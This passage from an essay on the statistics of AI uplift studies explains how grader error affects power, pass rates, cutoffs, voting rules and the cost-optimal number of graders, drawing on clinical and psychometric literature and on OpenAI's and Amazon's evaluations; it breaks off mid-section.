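Psychiatric trials face a similar problem, because clinicians often measure the outcome by rating patients' symptoms. Perkins, Wyatt and Bartko (2000), in *Penny-wise and pound-foolish*, calculated that raising the reliability of ratings from 0.7 to 0.9 reduces the number of patients needed by 22%, which follows from the 1/ρ rule (0.7 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.78). They argue that training raters, or averaging two ratings, pays for itself because the trial then needs fewer patients.

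Improving grader reliability can reduce the required number of participants more when reliability starts lower. For example, raising a single expert's reliability from 0.35 to 0.55 would cut the number of participants by 36%.

In *Effects of Interrater Reliability of Psychopathologic Assessment on Power and Sample Size*, Müller and Szegedi (2002) apply the same reasoning to schizophrenia and depression trials. They object to power calculations that assume perfect ratings and recommend using reliabilities estimated from real data. They also advise training raters and checking their agreement before a trial begins, when researchers can still change the sample size.

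Outcomes in the same trial may differ in reliability, as Müller and Szegedi also discuss. Nicholson and Holmes (2016), in *A note on statistical repeatability and study design for high‐throughput assays*, illustrate the effect on sample size with laboratory tests that measure many molecules at once. The study in their example would need 34 participants if the measurements were perfect. To have adequate power for about 60% of the molecules, it would need 38 participants with the most reliable of four tests and 136 with either of the two least reliable. An uplift study that scores accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success has fewer outcomes, but a sample large enough for the most reliable one may still be too small for the others.

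Inconsistency in patients' ratings of their own symptoms also raises the sample size a trial needs. *Conscientious use of patient-reported outcome measures in supportive care* describes a simulated trial with a pain score from 0 to 10 and a treatment effect of a third of a standard deviation. For 80% power, researchers would calculate that they need about 145 patients per group if they ignored the inconsistency and 185 if they allowed for it. By the 1/ρ rule, that increase corresponds to a reliability of about 0.78, well above what one expert usually achieves when scoring complex written work.

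### Why high reliability does not guarantee high power

The 1/ρ rule compares noisy grading with perfect grading of the same participants' work, so it does not imply that a trial with higher reliability has more power than a different trial with lower reliability. Psychologists have argued about how reliability relates to power since 1975, when Overall and Woodward observed in *Unreliability of difference scores* that a test of how much people change has the most power when the reliability of the change scores is zero. Nicewander and Price (1978) and Zimmerman and Williams (1986) made related arguments about comparisons between separate groups.

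Stanny, in *Test Reliability and Experimental Power*, a 1993 report for the US Navy, explains the result by writing the t-test in terms of true variance and error variance. For a given raw difference, power depends on the sum of the two variances, while reliability depends on their ratio. Zimmerman and Zumbo (2015), in *Resolving the Issue of How Reliability is Related to Statistical Power*, give an example of two hypothetical tests with reliabilities of 0.10 and 0.90 that have equal power because their scores have the same total variance.

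The same thing happens in variations on the example trial. Each row of the table has 20 people per arm and a raw difference of 1.6 points.

| SD of true scores | SD of grader error | Reliability | Power | Power with perfect grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 94% | Over 99% |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 60% | Over 99% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 60% | 69% |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 41% | 69% |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.69 | 28% | 38% |

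Reliability alone does not determine power. Trials with reliabilities of 0.20 and 0.80 both have 60% power, while two trials with a reliability of 0.50 have 94% and 41% power. When participants' true scores are more alike, reliability falls, but power rises because less variation obscures the model's effect.

Reliability does indicate how much power a trial could gain from better grading, as the last column shows. Better grading could raise power from 60% to nearly 100% in the trial with a reliability of 0.20, but only to 69% in the trial with a reliability of 0.80. In the second trial, most of the variation comes from the participants, so researchers would gain more by recruiting more people.

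A rubric can also raise reliability while lowering power. Stanny gives the case of a test that measures two abilities when the treatment affects only one. Suppose the example trial's rubric also gave points for general scientific knowledge, which the model did not change, and these points added 4 to the true variance. Reliability would rise from 0.50 to 0.67, but power would fall from 41% to about 30%.

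Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, traces much of the confusion to two meanings of reliability: the amount of error in the original units, which he calls absolute reliability, and ρ. He recommends that researchers comparing averages reduce error and, if necessary, study a more homogeneous group. An uplift trial restricted to people with similar training may detect an effect more easily, but it shows less about how the model would affect everyone else.

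Luck Lab's *Why experimentalists should ignore reliability and focus on precision* argues that reliability is the wrong way to think about data quality when comparing groups. Karvelis and Diaconescu reject that view.

Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about what stays constant when participants are more alike. Krajcsi's advice depends on the raw difference staying the same. Karvelis and Diaconescu instead hold the true *d* constant, so the raw difference shrinks along with the spread of true scores. If the standard deviation of true scores in the example trial fell from 2.0 to 1.0, power would rise from 41% to 60% under the first assumption and fall to about 20% under the second.

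Either assumption could be right for an uplift study. If participants score alike because they have similar backgrounds, the model may still add 1.6 points to the average plan. If they score alike because the task is so hard that nearly everyone is near the bottom of the scale, the difficulty may also reduce the model's benefit, and low reliability would then be a sign of low power. A pilot study with both arms can help distinguish the two cases because it estimates the raw difference between the arms as well as the spread of scores.

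*Further Comments on Reliability and Power of Significance Tests* (Humphreys, 1993) attributes the controversy to the fact that statisticians can vary each quantity separately, while researchers running real studies cannot. In an uplift study, the true scores are fixed once participants have written their plans, and only the grading can still improve. *Reliability of measurement and power of significance tests based on differences* (Zimmerman, Williams and Zumbo, 1993) accepts that power depends on reliability when either the true variance or the error variance is constant. With the true variance fixed, reducing grader error raises both reliability and power.

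The objection is correct about comparisons between trials, but it gives researchers no reason to tolerate noisy grading. To judge a trial's power, readers need the standard deviation of its scores in points and the raw difference it should be able to detect. To see how much the trial would gain from better grading, they also need the standard deviation of grader error in points, and they can't get any of these numbers from a reliability figure alone.

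### Comparing each person's work before and after

Some studies have each participant write one plan without the model and another with it, then test the average change. This removes much of the variation between people, because a skilled participant tends to do well both times. But it does not remove grader error, since each change score contains the grading errors from both plans.

Zimmerman and Zumbo give the variance of such a change when both plans have the same true variance and the same error variance:

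variance of change = 2 × true variance × (1 − correlation of true scores) + 2 × error variance

Suppose true scores in the example trial correlate 0.8 across the two sessions. The true variance of the change is 2 × 4 × 0.2 = 1.6, and its error variance is 2 × 4 = 8. The reliability of the change is therefore 1.6 ÷ 9.6, or 0.17, even though each plan's score has a reliability of 0.50. By the 1/ρ rule, the study needs six times as many participants as it would with perfect grading, while the two-arm trial needs twice as many.

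For 80% power, the approximate formula gives 5 people with perfect grading and 29 with one grader. Adjusting for small samples with the t-test raises these numbers to about 7 and 31.

The study with 31 people is still much smaller than the two-arm trial, which needs about 100 in total. Overall and Woodward argued that researchers should not reject change scores just because they are unreliable. In the extreme case where the model raises everyone's true score by exactly 1.6 points, the change scores have a reliability of zero because all the variation in them is grader error. With 20 people, power would then be about 67%, which is higher than the 59% when the reliability is 0.17.

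Joseph Fleiss objected in 1976 that people rarely all respond to a treatment in the same way. He argued that if the variation in their true responses is fixed, reducing error raises both reliability and power. Overall and Woodward (1976), in *Reassertion of the paradoxical power of tests of significance*, replied that zero reliability was only the extreme case of a continuous relationship, so their argument did not require identical responses. Both arguments hold, because Fleiss varied the error while Overall and Woodward varied the differences between people.

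Humphreys and Drasgow (1989), in *Some comments on the relation between reliability and statistical power*, add that the reliability of the two original scores still directly affects power. *Contradictions Can Never a Paradox Resolve* (Overall) makes the same point. Change scores help only if the before and after scores are well correlated, and error weakens that correlation. In the example, one grader's error reduces it from 0.8 to 0.4.

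This matters most when a before-and-after study also has a control arm, which it needs because people may improve just by doing the task twice. Suppose all 40 participants in the example trial write two plans, and the treatment arm gets the model only for the second. Researchers could compare the arms on the second plan's score alone, on the change in score between plans, or on the second score after adjusting for the first (analysis of covariance).

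| Comparison between arms | Power with perfect grading | Power with one grader |
|---|---|---|
| Second plan only | 69% | 41% |
| Change between plans | 97% | 36% |
| Second plan, adjusted for the first | 98% | 47% |

With perfect grading, using the first plan greatly increases power. With one grader, subtracting the first plan's score gives slightly less power than ignoring that plan, because the subtraction adds more variation from grader error than it removes from differences between people. Analysis of covariance avoids this by giving a noisy first score less weight, and Overall recommends it for randomized trials. Bacon (2004), in *The Contributions of Reliability and Pretests to Effective Assessment*, also treats reliable measures and a first test as two ways to increase power.

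These figures assume that a grader's errors on the two plans are unrelated. If the same grader scores both plans and dislikes the participant's approach each time, part of the error cancels when researchers subtract one score from the other. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the error variance of the change would fall from 8 to 4, and the reliability of the change would rise to 0.29. Using the same grader for both plans also cancels that grader's severity. But a grader who recognizes two plans as one person's work may guess which one was written with the model's help, which would defeat the blinding.

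It may be even harder to compare revised plans with the originals, as with the group in Gupta and colleagues' trial that planned alone before using the model. If participants kept most of what they had written, so that true scores on the two versions correlated 0.95, and graders' errors on the two versions were unrelated, the reliability of the change in score would be only 0.05. The errors would probably be related because the versions share so much text, so the actual reliability should be higher.

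Grading the first plans also doubles the number of scores needed. The adjusted analysis in the table reaches 47% power with 80 scores, while having two graders score only the second plans would reach about 52% with the same number.

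## How grader error biases pass rates and success thresholds

People who use uplift studies to set safeguards often care more about how many participants could have succeeded than about the quality of the average plan. Researchers estimate that number by counting the plans that graders pass or whose scores reach a cutoff. Apart from floor effects, random grader error averages out when researchers compare mean scores, but it biases pass rates however large the trial is. It shrinks the uplift ratio when successes are rare, and it can make the absolute difference between the arms smaller or larger.

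### False passes and missed successes

Suppose a plan deserves to pass if most of an unlimited pool of qualified graders would pass it. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of deserving plans that a grader passes, and specificity (Sp) is the share of undeserving plans that a grader fails. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), a paper about AI models that grade other models' answers, gives the classical formula for the result:

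observed pass rate = (Se + Sp − 1) × true pass rate + (1 − Sp)

The last term sets a minimum. Graders with a specificity of 0.95 will pass about 5% of the plans even if none deserves it.

If graders make mistakes at the same rates in both arms, this minimum cancels when researchers subtract one pass rate from the other:

observed difference = (Se + Sp − 1) × true difference

*A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* (Kahan, Feagan and Jairath, 2017) gives an example of how grading errors shrink a measured difference. A true difference of 20 percentage points appears as 18 points if graders wrongly fail 5% of cases that should pass and wrongly pass 5% of cases that should fail. It appears as 14 points if both error rates are 15%.

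The ratio can suffer much more than the difference. Take graders with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and true pass rates of 5% in the control arm and 25% in the treatment arm. The observed rates are

control: 0.75 × 5% + 5% = 8.75%

treatment: 0.75 × 25% + 5% = 23.75%

The difference falls by a quarter, from 20 percentage points to 15, but the ratio falls by nearly half, from 5.0 to 2.7. The trial also loses power, and by the standard approximate formula it would need about 91 people per arm for 80% power, compared with 46 if the graders made no mistakes.

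False passes cause nearly all the bias in the ratio, because they make up more than half of the control arm's passes. Missed successes reduce correct passes by the same fraction in each arm, so with perfect specificity and a sensitivity of 0.80, the observed rates would be 4% and 20%, and the ratio would still be 5.0. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) shows that this holds at any sensitivity, as long as it is equal in both arms.

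The bias gets worse as successes get rarer. If the true rates were 1% and 5%, the true ratio would again be 5.0, but the same graders would produce a ratio of 1.5. Even quite accurate classification can shrink a small ratio. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies*, a paper on linking health records, gives an example with true rates of 10% and 5%. A sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 reduce the ratio from 2 to 1.46.

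### Correcting a pass rate

Researchers who know the error rates can rearrange the formula, as Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen did in 1978:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for AI graders and notes that it is unbiased when the grader's sensitivity and specificity are known exactly. In practice, researchers have to estimate both, and a small error in the estimated specificity can greatly change the corrected pass rate.

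Cappelleri and Chambers corrected the results of a sildenafil (Viagra) trial for errors in how a questionnaire classified the men. On the questionnaire, 48% of the men who took the drug and 14% of those who took a placebo reached a score that counted as normal function, a ratio of 3.47. An earlier validation study had put the questionnaire's sensitivity at 0.97 and its specificity at 0.88. Correcting with these values changed the pass rates to 43% and 2%, and the ratio to 18.84. The absolute difference changed much less, from 34 to 41 percentage points.

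The corrected ratio is so large because, at a specificity of 0.88, misclassification would account for nearly all of the placebo group's successes. Small changes in specificity also change the ratio substantially. It would have been about 10 at a specificity of 0.90 and about 39 at 0.87. Below about 0.86, the formula would have returned a negative number of successes in the placebo group. Cappelleri and Chambers got a negative count in a second analysis of the same trial and dealt with it by raising the sensitivity from 0.74 to 0.76.

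*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when Se + Sp − 1 is small, because it divides by that value. The sildenafil trial shows that a corrected ratio can be unstable even when that value is large, if one group's observed pass rate is close to the false-pass rate. This is likely in the control arm of an uplift study.

To estimate the error rates, an uplift study would need a calibration sample of plans judged by a large panel. If 5% of 40 sampled plans deserve to pass, the estimate of sensitivity would come from only two plans. The estimate of specificity would come from the other 38, and if a grader wrongly passed two of those, the 95% interval for the false-pass rate would run from under 1% to about 18%. An observed pass rate of 8.75% in the control group is inside that interval, so the data would be consistent with a true pass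 rate of zero. Published kappas can't replace the calibration sample, because they depend on how rare successes are as well as on grader error.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes an adaptive way to choose the calibration sample, which narrows the confidence interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also examines PPI++, which avoids the division. PPI++ takes the panel's pass rate in the calibration sample and adjusts it according to the difference between the ordinary grader's pass rates in that sample and in the remaining work. Neither method helps much when there are only two successes. For a small trial, it would be better to report the corrected rates for a range of plausible error rates, which Cappelleri and Chambers mention as an extension of their own approach.

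### Noisy scores and a cutoff

In many studies, graders give only scores, and researchers count a plan as a pass if its score reaches a threshold. In the example trial, that threshold might be 8. A grader's random error can then fail a plan whose true score is at least 8 or pass one whose true score is lower.

The table compares the true pass rates with the pass rates measured by one grader, whose errors have the same standard deviation as the true scores. Each pair lists the control arm first.

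| Cutoff | True pass rates | Observed pass rates | True difference | Observed difference | True ratio | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30.9%, 61.8% | 36.2%, 58.4% | 31 points | 22 points | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 15.9%, 42.1% | 24.0%, 44.4% | 26 points | 20 points | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 6.7%, 24.2% | 14.4%, 31.0% | 18 points | 17 points | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 2.3%, 11.5% | 7.9%, 19.8% | 9 points | 12 points | 5.1 | 2.5 |
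| 9 | 0.6%, 4.5% | 3.9%, 11.5% | 4 points | 8 points | 7.2 | 3.0 |

At a cutoff of 8, grader error halves the ratio but increases the absolute difference from 9 points to 12. At a cutoff of 5, it shrinks the difference from 31 points to 22. The effect on the difference switches from a decrease to an increase at a cutoff of about 7.2. At a cutoff of 8, a report that gave only the ratio would therefore understate the model's effect, and one that gave only the difference would overstate it.

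Grader error raises an arm's measured pass rate when the cutoff is above the arm's average score. More plans then lie just below the cutoff than just above it, so more are wrongly passed than wrongly failed. Error lowers the pass rate when the cutoff is below the average, and the two kinds of mistake cancel when the cutoff is at the average.

*Influence of non-directional errors in anthropometric measurements and age estimation* (Grange, Mock and Collins, 2024) simulated the same process in surveys of child growth, which count children as stunted if they are at least two standard deviations below the expected height. Adding noise as large as the true variation raised the stunting rate from 16% to 24% when the average child was one standard deviation above the cutoff. It lowered the rate from 84% to 76% when the average child was one standard deviation below the cutoff, and did not change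 the rate when the average was at the cutoff. *The Effect of Random Error on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Grellety and Golden, 2016) likewise found that random error inflates the apparent rate of malnutrition, which is defined by measurements outside the healthy range.

Grader error changes each arm's pass rate by a different amount. In the example trial, a cutoff of 5 is between the two arms' means, so error raises the control rate and lowers the treatment rate, which narrows the gap between them. A cutoff of 8 is above both means, so error raises both rates. The treatment rate rises more (8.3 points against 5.6) because the treatment mean is 1.2 standard deviations below the cutoff, almost exactly the distance at which this much error adds the most passes. The control mean is 2.0 standard deviations below, so fewer control plans are close enough to the cutoff for error to push them over it.

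The larger observed difference at a cutoff of 8 does not make the trial more powerful, because the false passes also add variation. The trial would need about 127 people per arm for 80% power, compared with 114 if graders made no errors. Comparing average scores from the same grader would require only 50 per arm. A cutoff discards most of the information in a score, since it treats a 2 and a 7 alike. Cappelleri and Chambers therefore advise researchers to compare averages in the main analysis and use pass rates to help readers interpret the result.

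### Why equal noise produces unequal mistakes

The formula for the observed difference assumes that graders have the same sensitivity and specificity in both arms. Blinding may come close to ensuring this when graders judge success or failure directly. But when success is determined by applying a threshold to a score, the assumption fails even if graders are perfectly blinded and their errors are equally large in both arms.

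Graders are more likely to put a plan on the wrong side of a cutoff when its true score is close to that cutoff, as Katherine Flegal, Penelope Keyl and Javier Nieto explained in 1991. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* makes the same point about people near the boundary between two categories of diet. If the model raises true scores, treatment plans with true scores below 8 are closer to 8, on average, than control plans below 8, so graders pass a larger share of them by mistake.

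| At a cutoff of 8, one grader | Control arm | Treatment arm |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Specificity | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Share of undeserving plans passed | 6.6% | 13.7% |
| Share of passed plans that deserve it | 18% | 39% |

Graders are about twice as likely to pass a plan that should fail if its author had the model. This explains how the absolute difference in pass rates can grow, which could not happen under the formula with equal error rates.

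Heavner and Burstyn (2015), in *A Simulation Study of Categorizing Continuous Exposure Variables Measured with Error*, confirmed the pattern in a simulated population of a million children. They studied the reverse arrangement, dividing a noisy measure of chemical exposure at a cutoff and comparing children with and without signs of autism. Although the noise was the same for every child, the divided measure had higher sensitivity among the affected children and higher specificity among the others.

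When grader error rates differ between arms, a standard correction can make the estimate less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. Suppose researchers estimated sensitivity and specificity from control plans alone and applied them to both arms of the example trial. They would recover the true control rate of 2.3%, but their estimate for the treatment arm would be 23%, twice the true rate of 11.5%. The corrected ratio would be about 10 instead of 5. Calibration samples for threshold outcomes therefore need to include enough plans from each arm.

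The last row of the table shows that, with one grader, fewer than one in five of the control plans that pass have a true score of 8 or more, which matters to anyone who wants to examine the successful plans individually. The share that would succeed in practice may be even lower. Bartoš and Martinková treat false-positive rates calculated from reliability as lower bounds, because the calculation assumes that the ratings measure exactly what they are supposed to measure.

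### OpenAI's cutoff of 8 out of 10

Alongside average scores, OpenAI counted how many participants scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy on each task, its threshold for increased concern. In principle, only a 10 meant that a participant had completed the task, but OpenAI considered scores close to 10 worrying too. More participants with GPT-4 than without it reached 8 on almost every task. None of these differences was statistically significant under Barnard's exact test, which compares two proportions in small samples.

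Each comparison involved 25 people per arm, so such a test could detect only very large effects. At the example trial's observed rates, about two of the controls and five of the people with the model would pass, and a trial would need five times as many participants to detect that difference reliably.

OpenAI also ran the analysis at other cutoffs. On four of the five tasks, very few participants scored 9 or 10, so those cutoffs were uninformative. At both 7 and 8, access to GPT-4 increased the number of high scores among experts, but not by a statistically significant amount. OpenAI also counted the tasks on which each participant reached the cutoff, which uses more of the data than testing each task separately. OpenAI called the resulting effect sizes moderately large, but they were still not significant.

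Reporting several cutoffs protects against choosing the one with the most convenient result. But similar results at 7 and 8 are weak evidence that grader error had little influence, because both analyses use the same scores and so contain the same errors. Grader error can even make the results more similar. In the example trial, the true ratio doubles from 3.6 to 7.2 as the cutoff rises from 7 to 9, while the observed ratio rises only from 2.1 to 3.0. When Heavner and Burstyn plotted their results against the cutoff, more measurement error also made the curve flatter.

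Few people scored 9 or 10, so the cutoff of 8 was probably well above the average on most tasks. With a cutoff that high, random grading error adds passes to both arms, and the true ratio between the arms may have been larger than the observed one. The size of this gap depends on the size of the grading errors, and OpenAI's detailed rubric may have kept most of them small. But the rubric could also produce occasional large errors near the cutoff, because one disputed early step could move an answer from 9 to 6.

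### Amazon's expert-level criterion

For one of their criteria, Gupta and colleagues used a pass rate to judge whether the model gives instruction at the level of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. Experts rated the model-assisted work on a four-point scale, from far short of expert level to beyond it. They considered the criterion met if at least 10% of the sampled work received one of the top two ratings. All four domains met it, with 69% in the chemical domain, 68% in the radiological, 26% in the nuclear and 19% in the biological.

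A low threshold like this is sensitive to false passes. If no work deserved an expert-level rating but graders gave one to 10% of it anyway, the expected result would equal the threshold. Less frequent over-rating could still reach the threshold by chance. In a sample of 90 plans, graders with an 8% chance of over-rating each plan would reach it about 29% of the time, compared with about 4% of the time if the chance were 5%.

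How researchers combine ratings also affects the pass rate. Suppose two graders make independent errors, and each wrongly rates 5% of sub-expert work as expert-level. If one high rating were enough to pass, 9.75% of that work would pass, a rate nearly as high as the success threshold. If both graders had to rate it expert-level, only 0.25% would pass.

Over-rating explains some of the published results more plausibly than others. Suppose the graders recognized 80% of the work that deserved an expert-level rating, and the true share of such work was exactly 10%. To produce the 19% in the biological domain, they would have had to over-rate about 12% of the remaining work, compared with 20% in the nuclear domain and about two thirds in the chemical and radiological domains. The true share in the biological domain could therefore easily be below the threshold, while the true shares in the chemical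 and radiological domains almost certainly are not.

The criterion has no control arm to offset grader error. Graders could rate some unassisted plans on the same scale without knowing which they were. If 15% of those plans also received expert-level ratings, a result of 19% would be little evidence about the model. Researchers could also mix in a few plans that a larger panel had already judged to be below expert level, to estimate over-rating directly.

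Wrongly passing this criterion could not by itself produce a finding of uplift. Gupta and colleagues required a study to meet all their criteria for the model's capability, including a significant improvement over work done without the model. They describe expert-level instruction as a baseline capability that does not distinguish one domain from another. When graders over-rate, this criterion screens out almost nothing, so the finding depends on the other criteria.

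### Voting rules

When several graders judge each plan, researchers need a rule for combining their verdicts. The next table uses the same grader sensitivity (0.80) and specificity (0.95) as before, and the same true pass rates of 5% and 25%. It assumes the graders' mistakes are independent.

| Plan passes if | Deserving plans missed | Undeserving plans passed | Observed pass rates | Uplift ratio | People per arm for 80% power |
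|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader passes it | 20% | 5% | 8.8%, 23.8% | 2.7 | 91 |
| Either of two passes it | 4% | 9.8% | 14.1%, 31.3% | 2.2 | 89 |
| Both of two pass it | 36% | 0.25% | 3.4%, 16.2% | 4.7 | 82 |
| At least two of three pass it | 10.4% | 0.7% | 5.2%, 22.9% | 4.4 | 56 |
| Graders make no mistakes | 0% | 0% | 5.0%, 25.0% | 5.0 | 46 |

Requiring both graders to pass a plan brings the ratio closest to the true 5.0, because it removes nearly all the false passes. But it misses more than a third of the real successes, so a study using it would report that 16% of people with the model could succeed when the true figure is 25%. Requiring a pass from two of three graders gives almost as good a ratio, misses about a tenth of the successes and needs far fewer participants.

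The strict rule adds little grading work, because the second grader reads only the plans that the first one passed. With arms of equal size, that comes to about 1.16 readings per plan. Kahan and colleagues criticize a similar procedure in medical trials, in which a central expert reviews only the events that a local doctor has reported. They find it inconsistent to trust the doctor to rule events out but not to identify them, and they point out that both kinds of mistake bias the difference between the arms equally. In this example, the difference is 12.8 points under the strict rule and 15 with a single grader. Their argument is correct for the difference but not for the ratio, which false passes distort far more when successes are rare.

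Under the majority rule, a third grader has to read only the plans on which the first two disagree, because a third verdict cannot change the result when they agree. In this example the first two disagree on about 13% of the plans, so each plan needs an average of 2.13 readings rather than three. A tie-breaker is therefore much more useful with pass or fail verdicts than with averaged scores.

Passing a plan if either grader passes it is better suited to choosing plans for closer inspection than to estimating uplift. This rule misses only 4% of successes, which is useful because, as OpenAI observes, missing a real risk may be much worse than raising a false alarm. But it also passes so many inadequate plans that the control rate nearly triples and the ratio falls to 2.2.

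All these gains depend on the graders making different mistakes. Suppose half of one grader's false passes come from plans that would fool any grader, perhaps because they are fluent and leave out a step that few people would notice. Requiring two passes would then give a ratio of 3.2 instead of 4.7, and a majority of three would give 3.5 instead of 4.4. Kahan and colleagues found a similar limit in simulated trials with 500 patients per arm, in which perfect classification gave 80% power. With one assessor who made each kind of mistake 20% of the time, power fell to about 40%. Using three such assessors raised it to 56% if their verdicts were only weakly correlated, but added almost nothing if the correlation was 0.90. Going from five assessors to seven added less than four points, even when the correlation was weak.

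Cutoffs create some of this correlation even if the graders' errors are independent, because any grader is likely to pass a plan with a true score of 7.8 by mistake. In the example trial, requiring two scores of at least 8 would give pass rates of 2.3% and 8.6%, a ratio of 3.7. Averaging the two scores before applying the cutoff would give 5.1% and 16.4%, a ratio of 3.2. Both ratios are closer to the true ratio of 5.1 than the 2.5 from one grader, but they are still well below it.

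## How many graders a small trial needs

Extra graders improve comparisons of average scores as well as pass rates, but each one adds less than the last, and recruiting more participants may be a better use of the money. Two or three graders per plan is about right for the example trial, assuming they make different mistakes. That is a poor assumption for a panel of AI models.

### What averaging does to reliability

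When *k* graders score a plan independently, their errors partly offset one another, and the variance of the average error is one grader's error variance divided by *k*. With *T* for the variance of true scores and *E* for the variance of one grader's error,

reliability of the average = T ÷ (T + E/k) = kT ÷ (kT + E)

Dividing the top and bottom by T + E, the variance of a single score, turns *T* into ρ and *E* into 1 − ρ:

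reliability of the average = kρ ÷ (kρ + 1 − ρ) = kρ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula given earlier, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when it has more questions. Researchers can also turn it around to find how many graders they need for a target reliability:

graders needed = (target ÷ (1 − target)) × ((1 − ρ) ÷ ρ)

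If one grader's reliability is 0.50, reaching a reliability of 0.80 takes 4 graders and reaching 0.90 takes 9. If one grader's reliability is 0.35, reaching 0.80 takes 8 graders and reaching 0.90 takes 17.

Targets like these can mislead researchers comparing two arms, because high reliability does not guarantee high power. The table shows how adding graders affects power in the example trial and in a version with half as many participants.

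| Graders per plan | Reliability of the average | Power with 20 per arm | Power with 10 per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 41% | 22% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 52% | 28% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 57% | 31% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 61% | 34% |
| Perfect grading | 1.00 | 69% | 40% |

With 20 people per arm, adding a second grader raises power by 11 percentage points, a third adds 5 more, and a fourth and fifth together add only 4. Extra graders help more when each one is less reliable. If one grader's reliability were 0.35 and the true *d* were still 0.80, going from one grader to three would raise power from 31% to 49%.

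Extra graders cannot make up for having too few participants. With 10 people per arm, five graders writing 100 scores in total give 34% power, and even perfect grading would give only 40%. With 20 people per arm, one ordinary grader writing 40 scores gives 41%. Anthropic's trials had 6 to 12 people per arm, so better grading alone could not have given them good power to detect an effect of this size.

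### The cheapest mix of graders and participants

Suppose each participant costs *P* dollars to recruit, pay and supervise, and each reading of a plan by a grader costs *G* dollars. A trial with *k* graders per plan then costs P + kG per participant. For a given standard error, the number of participants must be proportional to T + E/k, so the total cost is proportional to

(T + E/k) × (P + kG) = TP + EG + kTG + EP/k

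Only the last two terms depend on the number of graders. One rises with *k* and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. Setting kTG equal to EP/k gives

k = √((E ÷ T) × (P ÷ G))

The number of graders that minimizes cost therefore depends on how noisy the graders are relative to the spread of true scores, and on how much each participant costs relative to each grading. It does not depend on the effect size or the desired power.

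In the example trial the two variances are equal. With invented costs of $2,000 per participant and $300 per grading, *k* is √6.67, or about 2.6, so the best number of graders is two or three. The next table gives the cost of reaching 80% power with each number of graders.

| Graders per plan | Participants needed in total | Cost of participants | Cost of grading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $200,000 | $30,000 | $230,000 |
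| 2 | 76 | $152,000 | $45,600 | $197,600 |
| 3 | 68 | $136,000 | $61,200 | $197,200 |
| 5 | 62 | $124,000 | $93,000 | $217,000 |

Using two graders costs almost the same as using three, and using one costs about 17% more than using three. Researchers don't have to get the number exactly right, but relying on a single grader doesn't save money here. A single grader is also a poor choice when the budget is fixed. The example trial, with one grader and 40 people, would cost $92,000. For $800 more, three graders could score the plans of 32 people, and power would rise from 41% to 47%.

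The number of graders must be whole, so a trial can't use 2.6 per plan, and a simpler rule is useful in practice. If a trial already has *k* graders per plan, adding one lowers the total cost when (E ÷ T) × (P ÷ G) is greater than k × (k + 1). In the example, 6.67 is just above 2 × 3, so a third grader lowers the cost slightly, but it is well below 3 × 4, so a fourth does not.

Because the formula takes a square root, changing the assumptions has a limited effect on the number of graders. A one-grader reliability of 0.35 gives 3.5 graders, and 0.55 gives 2.3. Costs can vary more than reliability. RAND's participants worked for up to 80 hours each, and if each such participant cost $10,000, the formula would give about six graders. If participants again cost $2,000 but the plans were so long that grading each one cost $1,000, using one grader or two would be equally economical.

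The formula leaves out the fixed cost of finding, vetting and training each grader, which favors a smaller panel. It also assumes that researchers can recruit as many participants as they can pay for. If only 20 suitable people exist, more grading is the only remaining way to reduce the noise, though it doesn't reduce it much.

### When graders make the same mistakes

All of this assumes that graders' errors are independent. If the graders' errors correlate at *r*, the variance of their average error is E × (1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k, so they are worth

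k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r) independent graders

As *k* grows, this approaches 1/r. At a correlation of 0.5, no panel can be worth more than two independent graders.

| Graders per plan | Worth if r = 0.2 | Worth if r = 0.5 | Power in the example trial if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 46% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 48% |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 50% |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 2.0 | 52% |

When graders are drawn at random from the pool that defines the true score, their errors are uncorrelated. Their errors become correlated when the graders resemble one another more than they resemble the pool. For example, colleagues from one firm may all put more weight on the same step, or a training session may teach every grader the same questionable rule.

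Shared errors also inflate agreement coefficients. In the example trial with *r* at 0.5, half of each grader's error variance is common to both graders, and an agreement coefficient counts that half as a real difference between plans. The one-grader ICC would be (4 + 2) ÷ 8, or 0.75, instead of 0.50. The Spearman-Brown formula would then predict a reliability of 0.86 for the two graders' average, but the correct value is 0.57. A study whose graders tend to make the same errors can therefore report a higher coefficient than a study with more varied graders and more accurate scores.

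When graders' errors are this strongly correlated, researchers should also buy fewer gradings. More graders of the same kind cannot reduce the shared part of the error, so it behaves like extra variation between participants. At the costs used above, the cheapest number of gradings falls from 2.6 to 1.5. Hiring graders from different employers and specialties helps more than hiring more similar ones.

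### When graders see different gaps

Graders may also differ in how much better they find the AI-assisted plans. If all *k* graders score every plan and there are *n* people in each arm,

squared standard error = 2 × (T + E/k) ÷ n + (variance of graders' gaps) ÷ k

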